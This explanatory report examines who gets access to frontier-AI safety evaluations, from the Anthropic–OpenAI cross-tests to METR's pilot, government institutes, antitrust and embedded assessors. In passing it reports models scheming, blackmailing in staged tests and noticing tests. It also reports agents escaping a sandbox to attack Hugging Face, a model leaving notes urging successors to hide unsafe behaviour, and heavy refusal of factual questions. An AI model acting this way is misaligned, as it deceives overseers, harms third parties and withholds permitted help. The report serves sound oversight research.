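# Who should be entitled to access shared frontier-AI safety evaluations

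## What is shared in frontier-AI safety testing, and what counts as access?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, built by the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The category has no agreed boundary. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI", and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability, with no threshold of computing power. Legislators want a threshold that someone can check, so California's 2025 statute covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including later rounds of training, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide.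 A very capable model trained with less computing power than that would count as a frontier model under the capability definitions but not under California's.

A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. "Capture the flag" is a simple test of dangerous capabilities, which the UK government's AI Security Institute describes using in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system and gives the model software tools to find it. A program then checks whether the model has returned the flag. Biological capabilities are harder to test because it would be unsafe to have a model make a pathogen. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an alternative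 called an uplift study. Two groups of people attempt selected steps of a laboratory protocol, one with the model and the other with only a web search, and the difference between their success rates indicates how much risk the model adds.

Behaviour tests measure a model's habits rather than its abilities. For *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, built scenarios in which a model's objectives conflict. They counted "covert actions", cases where the model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to the task. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of tests, and in 0.4% after extra training meant to stop them. The researchers warn that some of this fall may be illusory, because models are getting better at recognising tests.

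According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), no established method can give high confidence about a model's worst-case risks, and UK AISI regards the science as too young for evaluations to serve as certificates. The evidence people get from access to an evaluation therefore varies in quality, and they may need to know a good deal about how the testers produced it.

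Developers run many of these tests themselves, but they also invite outsiders. OpenAI does so, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), because outsiders can check its safety claims, catch its blind spots and add to public trust. Some outsiders also know things that the developer does not. A state body, for instance, can build national-security information into its tests. There is some evidence that outside testing works. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can act on other computer systems for its user. The CAISI team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time. This is OpenAI's own account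 of a successful collaboration, and companies have less reason to write about unsuccessful ones.

### Four things a person may want to see

"Access to the evaluation" can mean access to the results, the test material, the model, or the developer's internal records and staff.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades what a developer can disclose about its internal tests, from a yes or no to a complete report. The lowest level is an attestation. METR, a non-profit evaluator, once received only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. The middle level includes methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. The highest level is a full report, with transcripts of the sessions in which experts tried to draw harmful output from the model. The public usually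 gets a "system card", the developer's report on a new model. Evaluators told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that no standard governs what such reports include.

Test material means the questions, tasks, marking schemes and scoring software. It often belongs to the tester, who then has reason to keep it secret from the developer. A developer that holds the questions can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make that model's score unreliable. UK AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests while it runs them, and is still working out how much it can tell a company without giving away its full method.

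Testers can have three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets them query the model and read its output. Grey-box access also lets them see some internal values, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets them inspect and modify the whole model. The number of days testers have with the model also matters, as does the version they get, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests can hide what it is able to do.

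*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "outside-the-box" access largely to mean access to internal records and staff: training data, source code, documentation, logs and the organisation's papers about its own decisions. Logs can show what a model did in ordinary use, outside tests. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of legal disputes over AI, identifies seven kinds of thing that companies hold and their opponents lack. Most argument has been about the model and the data, but the study concludes that these two do not determine how a system behaves. A tester with full white-box access may still not know what the company's engineers noticed and decided to ignore.

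### Who tests, who pays, who reads

Any evaluation involves four roles: the tester, the developer of the model, the funder, and the reader of the findings. A company that tests its own model fills all four, at least until it publishes. When outsiders take part, the roles are divided. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced one such arrangement in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body and CAISI's predecessor, was to write tests with Scale, a private company. Scale would run the tests, and the developer would choose whether to share the results with the institute, so the government could help design a test without ever seeing the results.

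The funder should be treated as a separate role because funding can bias findings even when no one falsifies them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many assessors are small and depend on income from the companies they assess. Non-cash benefits can also influence assessors. NPR reports that METR takes no fees from AI companies, but METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing time give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

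The tester's role can also be split. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the resources needed to run it, including access to the models. Their main example is a 2025 exercise in which several governments' institutes tested AI agents together. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but the researchers found no record that it ran any model. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing. The Kenyan staff took part and are named on the report, but did not have what they would need to repeat the work alone.

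### One request, four meanings

Suppose a developer has tested a new, unreleased model for virology knowledge, hacking skill and covert behaviour. Four parties write to the developer, each asking to "see the safety evaluation".

The first request is from a university biologist who doubts that the virology questions measure anything a real attacker would need. A summary score is useless to her. She wants the questions, the marking scheme and a sample of the model's answers, but doesn't need the company's source code. If an outside evaluator wrote the test, the developer may not be free to share it. The material is also an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm if it spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a finding that frontier models already surpass PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology protocols,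 so good questions with good answers could be dangerous. She might reasonably get to see a selection under supervision, with an agreement about what she may publish.

A rival developer wants to know how the tests work, so that it can run them on its own models, and whether the testers found a trick that defeats safeguards, since the same trick may defeat its own. The developer can share much of this without giving the rival access to the new model. Querying the model is a bigger request, and seeing its internals is a bigger one still, because a skilled tester can work out details of the model's size and design from the probabilities it returns, as Charnock and colleagues note. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested models that the other had already released, according to OpenAI.

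The foreign government institute wants to test the model itself before its own citizens start using it, so even a full report from the developer won't be enough. The institute will ask for access to the unreleased model, preferably including a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. It will also ask to talk to the staff who know the model best, and it will want to keep its test questions private. The two sides will need to negotiate an agreement that goes beyond the biologist's confidentiality form and covers security, who sees the findings, and what happens if the institute discovers something that bears on national security.

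The ordinary user wants to know whether the product will be safe for her or her teenage son. If the company releases the model to the public, she will have black-box access to it, but that access will hardly answer her question. She needs the test results in plain language, with some indication of what the testers left out. An August 2026 update from OpenAI on its GPT-5.6 models, which includes tests against safety standards for under-18s, is roughly the kind of document that would help her. The developer can fairly ask her to wait until release, but asking the foreign institute to wait would defeat the purpose of its request.

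### Permission, entitlement and who decides

Whether the developer has to answer these letters is a separate question. A permission is access that the developer may give or withhold, so someone who is refused can only ask again. Someone with an entitlement can insist on access, and can take a refusal to a court, a regulator or some other body with power over the developer.

Assessors can have deep access to a company's models and still depend on the company's permission. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive: intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and discussions with its engineers. Few outsiders have ever had this much access. Yet in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses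 which staff they may speak to, which Mother Jones criticises in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Access by permission can still include small entitlements. Under the terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential details from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. If those terms bind OpenAI, Apollo has a modest claim to publish unfavourable findings, but no claim to be invited back.

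Developers, then, mostly decide what is shared and who gets access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret it. Governments sometimes make these decisions, for instance when their institutes divide up the work of a joint exercise, but CAISI and UK AISI both gained access to OpenAI's models through voluntary agreements.

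For a long time, it was hard to find out how the companies made these decisions. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, called the procedures "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation". They noted that OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for trust. They proposed that each company publish a "Responsible Access Policy" based on a grid, with rows for the groups who might ask for access (governments and their institutes, trusted auditors, researchers, and the public) and columns for styles of access, from a chat window to a downloadable copy of the model. The company would fill in each box according to the evidence on risk and benefit, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access. This was a sensible remedy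 for arbitrariness, but the company would still set the rules, and the grid covered access only to the model, not to test material or internal records.

Since then, access arrangements have become more transparent, but developers' discretion over them has declined less. Charnock and colleagues define levels of access and match them to the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for. Several evaluators now publish the conditions under which they worked, following a voluntary standard called AEF-1, and the disclosures can be embarrassing. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology skills, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model but got four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

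Some American states have also begun to legislate. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate independent verification organisations, expert bodies that check AI systems against set criteria, but developers don't have to hire one. Illinois went further in July, requiring its large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the Illinois requirement obliges developers to have an auditor but doesn't give any particular outsider the right to be one.

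## How has pooled testing been organised, and who was let in?

Hardly any outsider has a right to test a frontier model, so joint testing has been done by invitation or by contract. Two rival companies have tested each other's models, a non-profit has assessed four companies in one exercise, and government institutes have tested models under agreements with the developers and alongside one another. In most of these arrangements, the developers made the final decision on who took part.

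### Two rivals test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already on the market. Like paying customers, the testers reached the models through the API, the interface that lets outside software send queries to a model. Their main privilege was that each company relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), who wrote up Anthropic's half in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, say that the companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.

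Access was still a little uneven. Some models write out private reasoning before they answer. Anthropic had to leave out any test that depended on reading this reasoning in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's testers could evidently read at least some of Claude Opus 4's, since their report quotes passages of it.

For the most laborious part of its work, Anthropic used an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse requests. The auditor played the user in thousands of simulated conversations, building odd or high-stakes situations from about 250 starting instructions. Claude then graded the transcripts, almost always without information about which model had produced them, and staff reviewed some by hand.

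On these tests o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially when the simulated user wanted help with something harmful. They gave advice on buying nuclear materials on the dark web and on planning attacks at sporting events, and in most cases a direct request was enough. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, agreeing with users or praising them too readily. In the worst conversations the model eventually endorsed the user's apparent delusions, which happened most with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Opus 4. When Anthropic staged scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had altered the scenarios for those two models and doesn't compare these figures with its other results.

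OpenAI tested whether models stick to their developer's instructions when a user pushes against them, how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around their safeguards), how often they make up facts, and whether they scheme. The Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 at sticking to instructions but were weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks. They refused to answer up to 70% of the factual questions. OpenAI read this as a sign that they can detect their own uncertainty, but the refusals also made them less useful. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off.

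Neither set of results is a reliable ranking of the models. Anthropic ran the OpenAI models in software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all conversations, which Anthropic attributes almost entirely to its own set-up. One of OpenAI's tests of instructions favoured Claude, because human testers had found the hostile prompts by probing OpenAI's models. A rival's tests are more useful for finding things the developer hadn't thought to look for. OpenAI, for example, describes Anthropic's scenarios on whistleblowing and "Spirituality & Gratitude" as outside its usual concerns.

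The two companies chose each other. No other developer took part and no outside body ran the tests, though Bowman and colleagues thank Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research for helping to arrange the exercise. The public could read both reports, which included selected extracts from the conversations. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which wasn't available during the testing, so the reports described faults in models that OpenAI was replacing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal paper (Felstead, 2025), counts the restriction to released models as a potential shortfall of the exercise. If a rival finds a serious flaw in a model that millions of people already use, the developer can patch the model but it is too late to withhold its release.

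Anthropic didn't expect to coordinate this closely with another developer often. Bowman and colleagues write that doing so takes a great deal of organising and often calls for expertise in models the testers don't know well. They think it more practical to publish test materials that any developer or outside evaluator can use, which Anthropic had begun to do. Publishing would give far more people access than a bilateral deal, but only to the test materials. Someone who downloads Anthropic's scenarios still needs a model to run them on, and may be blocked by the filters that the two companies relaxed for each other.

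OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have come close to a second exchange. The Information reported on the talks in September 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models but, as in the first exchange, not to unreleased ones, and would promise to keep none of the other's data. Accounts of what happened next conflict. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes negotiations still under way, while Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the companies dropped the deal after it had reached the contracts stage. The Information's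 "neared" fits Ehsan's version better, but his is a single account on an investment site. Either way, there appears to have been no second exchange by late September 2026.

Companies can also share information without testing each other's models. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among member firms in March 2025. Felstead lists the forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He found very few public details of how the agreement works, so outsiders can't tell what the members share.

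### One evaluator inside four companies' affairs

In February 2026 METR began assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to find out whether AI agents used inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process and covers 16 February to 16 March.

METR first negotiated agreements with the companies. Each company then gave METR access to the most capable model or models it had internally, including the raw chain of thought, which is the unedited reasoning a model writes before answering. Each also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR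 wrote a public report about all four. It came out on 19 May and ran to over 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

This was much deeper access than Anthropic and OpenAI had given each other the summer before. One likely reason is that METR doesn't sell a competing model, so a company loses less by letting METR see what it is about to release. METR also assessed each company over a period, whereas outside evaluators usually assess one model when it is released. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls periodic assessment much more promising for this kind of risk. A company can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, in which case a test timed to the public launch would come too late or not at all.

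None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR regards this as a real improvement, because some of its earlier agreements had required the company's review and approval of certain evaluation reports. METR sent the companies a courtesy draft one week before the planned publication date and told them it was giving notice, not asking permission, though it made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

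Other terms gave the companies more control. A company could leave the pilot for any reason until it had approved any of its non-public information for the report, and METR would not tell the public that it had left. This presumably made it easier to sign up to an untried process, but it also means that a reader who sees four participants listed can't tell whether a fifth withdrew, perhaps after reading an unwelcome private report. The threat of leaving could matter even if no company carried it out, since one departure would have deprived METR of part of its evidence and a quarter of its participants.

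The redaction rule left more to METR's judgement. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a test it admits was subjective. METR states in the published report that, except where noted, nothing important to the conclusions is missing. But it also discloses that the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the report did not flag these cuts. METR's conclusions may well be sound, but a reader who wanted to check them, or to draw different ones from the same evidence, would be working from material that the companies had partly selected.

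METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies, which affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, although a customer, investor or regulator might want them. METR stands by the report but says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It wants future assessments, by itself or others, to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

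The report covers no other frontier developer. xAI, for example, is not among the participants, although METR's *Featured Research* page lists it among the companies that have given METR access to their models and free use of them for its work. No second evaluator examined the same internal evidence. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring systems, but this was a separate project that an Anthropic employee had proposed.

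METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026, but there is no public sign yet that it has begun. Its list of risk assessments has no second Frontier Risk Report, and the newest entry, from 26 August, is an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. The list is weak evidence that a second round hasn't started, because METR published the first report two months after the assessment window closed.

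### Governments as testers

Government institutes have mostly obtained access through agreements with individual developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to new models before and after release. That November the American and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Anthropic supplied the model, and the public could read what the institutes chose to publish.

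By 2025 the developers were giving government testers much more than a finished model. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to the models it uses to monitor safety. The institute was testing safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August of that year. Anthropic let the American and British institutes test Claude at several stages of development, along with the classifiers (screening programs) it uses to catch jailbreaks. The testers found a jailbreak so serious that Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard architecture instead of patching the flaw. Anthropic concluded that deeper access helps government testers find more sophisticated flaws.

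These details come from blog posts that the companies themselves chose to publish. The agreements give access to two governments, and everyone else depends on what the parties disclose. Testing has apparently increased. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 newsletter by the commentator aicentral, puts the US institute's total at more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, many of them before release. It also claims that the labs share the results "across the group". That would be far broader pooling than OpenAI or Anthropic has described, and it needs better evidence than a newsletter.

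The US institute's plan with Scale AI, announced in February 2025, would have opened government testing to more developers. A developer would take the tests once and could then send the results to several countries' institutes. Scale AI said that model builders of all sizes could take part. Until then, according to FedScoop, the institute had tested only with large companies. The plan had practical appeal, since a small developer can't easily host ten governments in turn, and each government would otherwise need to build its own testing facilities.

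However, this was a limited plan for sharing results. Scale mentioned tests of mathematics, reasoning and coding, which give some indication of a model's general ability but little direct evidence of whether it would help someone make a weapon. Scale also had commercial ties to the industry, because its main business was supplying training data for AI. Both accounts of the arrangement date from its launch, so they describe what the partners intended.

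Governments have their own forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Like the American and British institutes, it has since dropped "safety" from its name. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has its own frontier developers, isn't a member. Neither is India, although the members planned to meet at the India AI Impact Summit. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs. Most of the world's population therefore lives in countries outside the Network, including many people who use the models its members test.

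Members of the Network don't all take the same part in its joint tests. In the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute contributed material but apparently ran no models. The Network still has a substantive reason to include a wide range of countries. At a 2025 meeting in San Diego, the members agreed that evaluators should consider how models perform across languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in one language may work differently in another. A test written only by English speakers could miss safeguards that fail in other languages.

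At the San Diego meeting, members also generally agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and state the main findings in terms a non-specialist can follow. They did not agree on what information evaluators should share or withhold. Publishing a method in full makes a result easier to check, but it may help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. A later section discusses the further problem of how members should pass results to governments outside the Network.

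The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has so far given outsiders guidance more readily than access. Its *Best Practice* document, published in 2026 while Britain was coordinating the Network, is meant for third-party evaluators in and beyond the member countries. It explains how to choose a public test, run it on a model and check the automatic scoring. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of models' behavioural tendencies and studies of whether a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks, which are the tests for which access is hardest to get. A newcomer could follow the whole document with a public model and public questions, without anyone's permission.

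### Why competitors hesitate to pool their tests

A company that wants to test a rival's models has to consider competition law as well as protecting its own secrets. In the United States the main provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead explains, courts apply it in two ways. They normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output without considering their benefits, which is known as the *per se* rule. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the states and private parties can all bring cases, and private parties may claim three times their losses.

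A joint safety test can involve conversations similar to those in a price-fixing scheme. If a company lets a competitor test a model six weeks before launch, the competitor's testers learn roughly when the model is coming and what it can do. Their employer could use this to adjust its own release date or prices. Felstead warns that exchanging such information can make collusion easier even without a formal agreement. The danger is greatest with unreleased models, which are also the most useful to test.

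The legal risk grows when companies agree to act on the results. Felstead discusses a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which developers stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause similar work. A company that pauses entirely on its own initiative has made no agreement, so a court would have little to object to. If several companies sign a contract to pause together, they risk *per se* condemnation because they have agreed to restrict output. In another version of the scheme, each company separately agrees with a shared auditor to pause whenever the auditor reports that another company's model has failed. Felstead thinks a court might still see this as a coordinated restriction, although the auditor's independence and the use of objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. Companies that pause because a law requires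 it would not violate antitrust law.

METR's pilot resembles the shared auditor in having one evaluator and several competing companies. By METR's account, however, nobody promised to pause anything, and METR avoided comparing the companies in public. The pilot therefore lacks the feature that troubles Felstead most, but it also leaves the evaluator with far fewer ways to respond to a dangerous result beyond publishing it.

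Felstead thinks ordinary safety collaboration, such as testing each other's models, reporting incidents to one another and building test models together, would probably survive a challenge under competition law. He worries that uncertainty alone may deter companies, since an investigation is expensive and embarrassing even for a company that wins. The evidence that it does deter them is suggestive at best. Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that clearer rules would help determine whether and how labs could collaborate on safety standards, but a year later it exchanged tests with OpenAI under the existing law. Their abandoned or unfinished 2026 deal reportedly excluded unreleased models and barred the companies from retaining data. A cautious competition lawyer might recommend those terms, but a company simply protecting its trade secrets would want them too, so they don't show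 whether the companies were worried about competition law or about their secrets.

One of Felstead's remedies is for Congress to expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which already guarantees that courts judge many joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead believes the current Act would probably cover companies that jointly design and try out tests under a contract. The Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so he would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific safety finding, with a time limit and a process that others can review.

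Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". Felstead sees considerable merit in this. The draft would let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. This safeguard matters because a company could describe many exchanges as safety work.

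The two agencies could act without Congress by issuing new guidelines. Their 2000 guidelines described "safety zones" for collaborations the agencies would presume lawful, such as those whose partners held no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. Felstead wants a replacement that explicitly protects AI safety research, but he concedes that the old market-share limit would probably not have helped the leading AI companies. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on new guidelines, but by July they had issued none, according to aicentral. New guidelines would not stop a private party from suing.

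In the meantime, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter by describing what it plans to do. The department replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. A favourable reply states only what the department intends at present. Felstead sees no legal obstacle to asking now, and suggests that companies are holding back because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before.

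These remedies would all allow competitors to admit one another without obliging them to admit anyone else. Felstead expects pooled computing power to help smaller labs test their models, but under his proposals a smaller lab would still need an invitation. aicentral objects that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model can meet it. An exemption for safety work could therefore protect an arrangement that keeps competitors out.

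That objection is already relevant to a planned standards body. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes it as self-regulatory, modelled on the organisation that oversees American brokers and investment firms. The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The 1993 Act extends the rule of reason to standards development organisations, so the body might have some legal protection from the start if it qualified as one. Smaller developers would have good reason to ask who may join, and whether they will have to meet its standards even if they can't join.

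## What happens when a company chooses its own evaluators?

An embedded assessor is a third-party evaluator who works temporarily inside a developer, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to host assessors from four organisations, two months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders access close to an employee's. OpenAI chose the organisations, agreed a question with each and decided which evidence they could see. The case gives a fair idea of how much outsiders can learn when a company grants access voluntarily, and of what the company still controls.

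### Six days after the Hugging Face attack

The promise followed an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents when they escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

OpenAI afterwards let two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigate on site, at first for only two days. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing their total to six days. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they warn in their report that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident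 or very hard to understand. With more time, the investigators could have checked more of the evidence themselves, though none of this refutes their findings.

The investigators didn't have to persuade OpenAI that there was something to investigate. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and a refusal to let anyone look would have been conspicuous. An evaluator who wants to look for problems before an incident has no such event to point to, and depends much more on the company's goodwill.

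The case for letting evaluators in earlier is that some problems start long before a model is finished. Outside testers have usually seen only the final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Testers can't learn either of these by querying a finished model.

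According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, many researchers, including Apollo's, believe that outside observers stationed permanently at OpenAI could have prevented the attack. That is hard to establish, because OpenAI's own safety staff were already there and did not prevent it. The outsiders would have needed to notice something the staff missed or to be freer to raise the alarm.

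### Two pledges and an accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. thezvi describes Anthropic's pledge as "employee-level access", while Altman's phrase was "employee-like access", as quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

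Neither phrase is precise. Finance staff can't normally inspect a model's training data, so "employee-like" access depends on which employee is meant. In an October proposal quoted by Mother Jones, METR suggested a more useful standard, that evaluators should ideally see as much of the company's code and infrastructure as staff who research the same subject. This would include its software for training and simulation. By that standard, an outsider studying OpenAI's monitoring would see roughly what OpenAI's own monitoring researchers see.

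On 22 September, before it announced who its outside assessors would be, OpenAI published four areas for them to examine and seven principles for them to follow, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The principles give the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. This is ordinary practice in computer security, because a public description of an unrepaired flaw can help an attacker. The delay also gives the company time to prepare its response to an embarrassing report.

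On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

OpenAI now had two commitments, and Altman's pledge was stronger than the accord. ITPro quotes the company as saying that the accord commits it to "independent assessments of our safety controls". A short assessment of a few controls might satisfy that wording but would fall well short of what Altman had promised. When OpenAI announced its assessors in November, it cited the accord. thezvi finds it plausible that the company was meeting the accord's terms, but takes its silence about Altman's pledge as a sign that it was retreating from the stronger commitment.

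### Apollo's agreement

OpenAI announced the four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's agreement has the most detailed public terms. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months to study "subversion", which means attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had already found similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving notes during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

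Apollo is to assess four claims, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- If a model did reason about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints from training, relevant training data and test results, and records of when staff intervened in training. Apollo will also see monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. According to UA.News, it can query the checkpoints itself and read the models' reasoning, where available, alongside the rewards they received in training. If a model behaves deceptively, Apollo should be able to go back through earlier checkpoints to see when the behaviour appeared and what the training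 was rewarding at the time, which no test of a finished model allows.

The access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. This last condition is useful but hard to police. A record of a failed training method may be both commercially valuable and embarrassing, and Apollo will have trouble telling which reason led OpenAI to withhold it.

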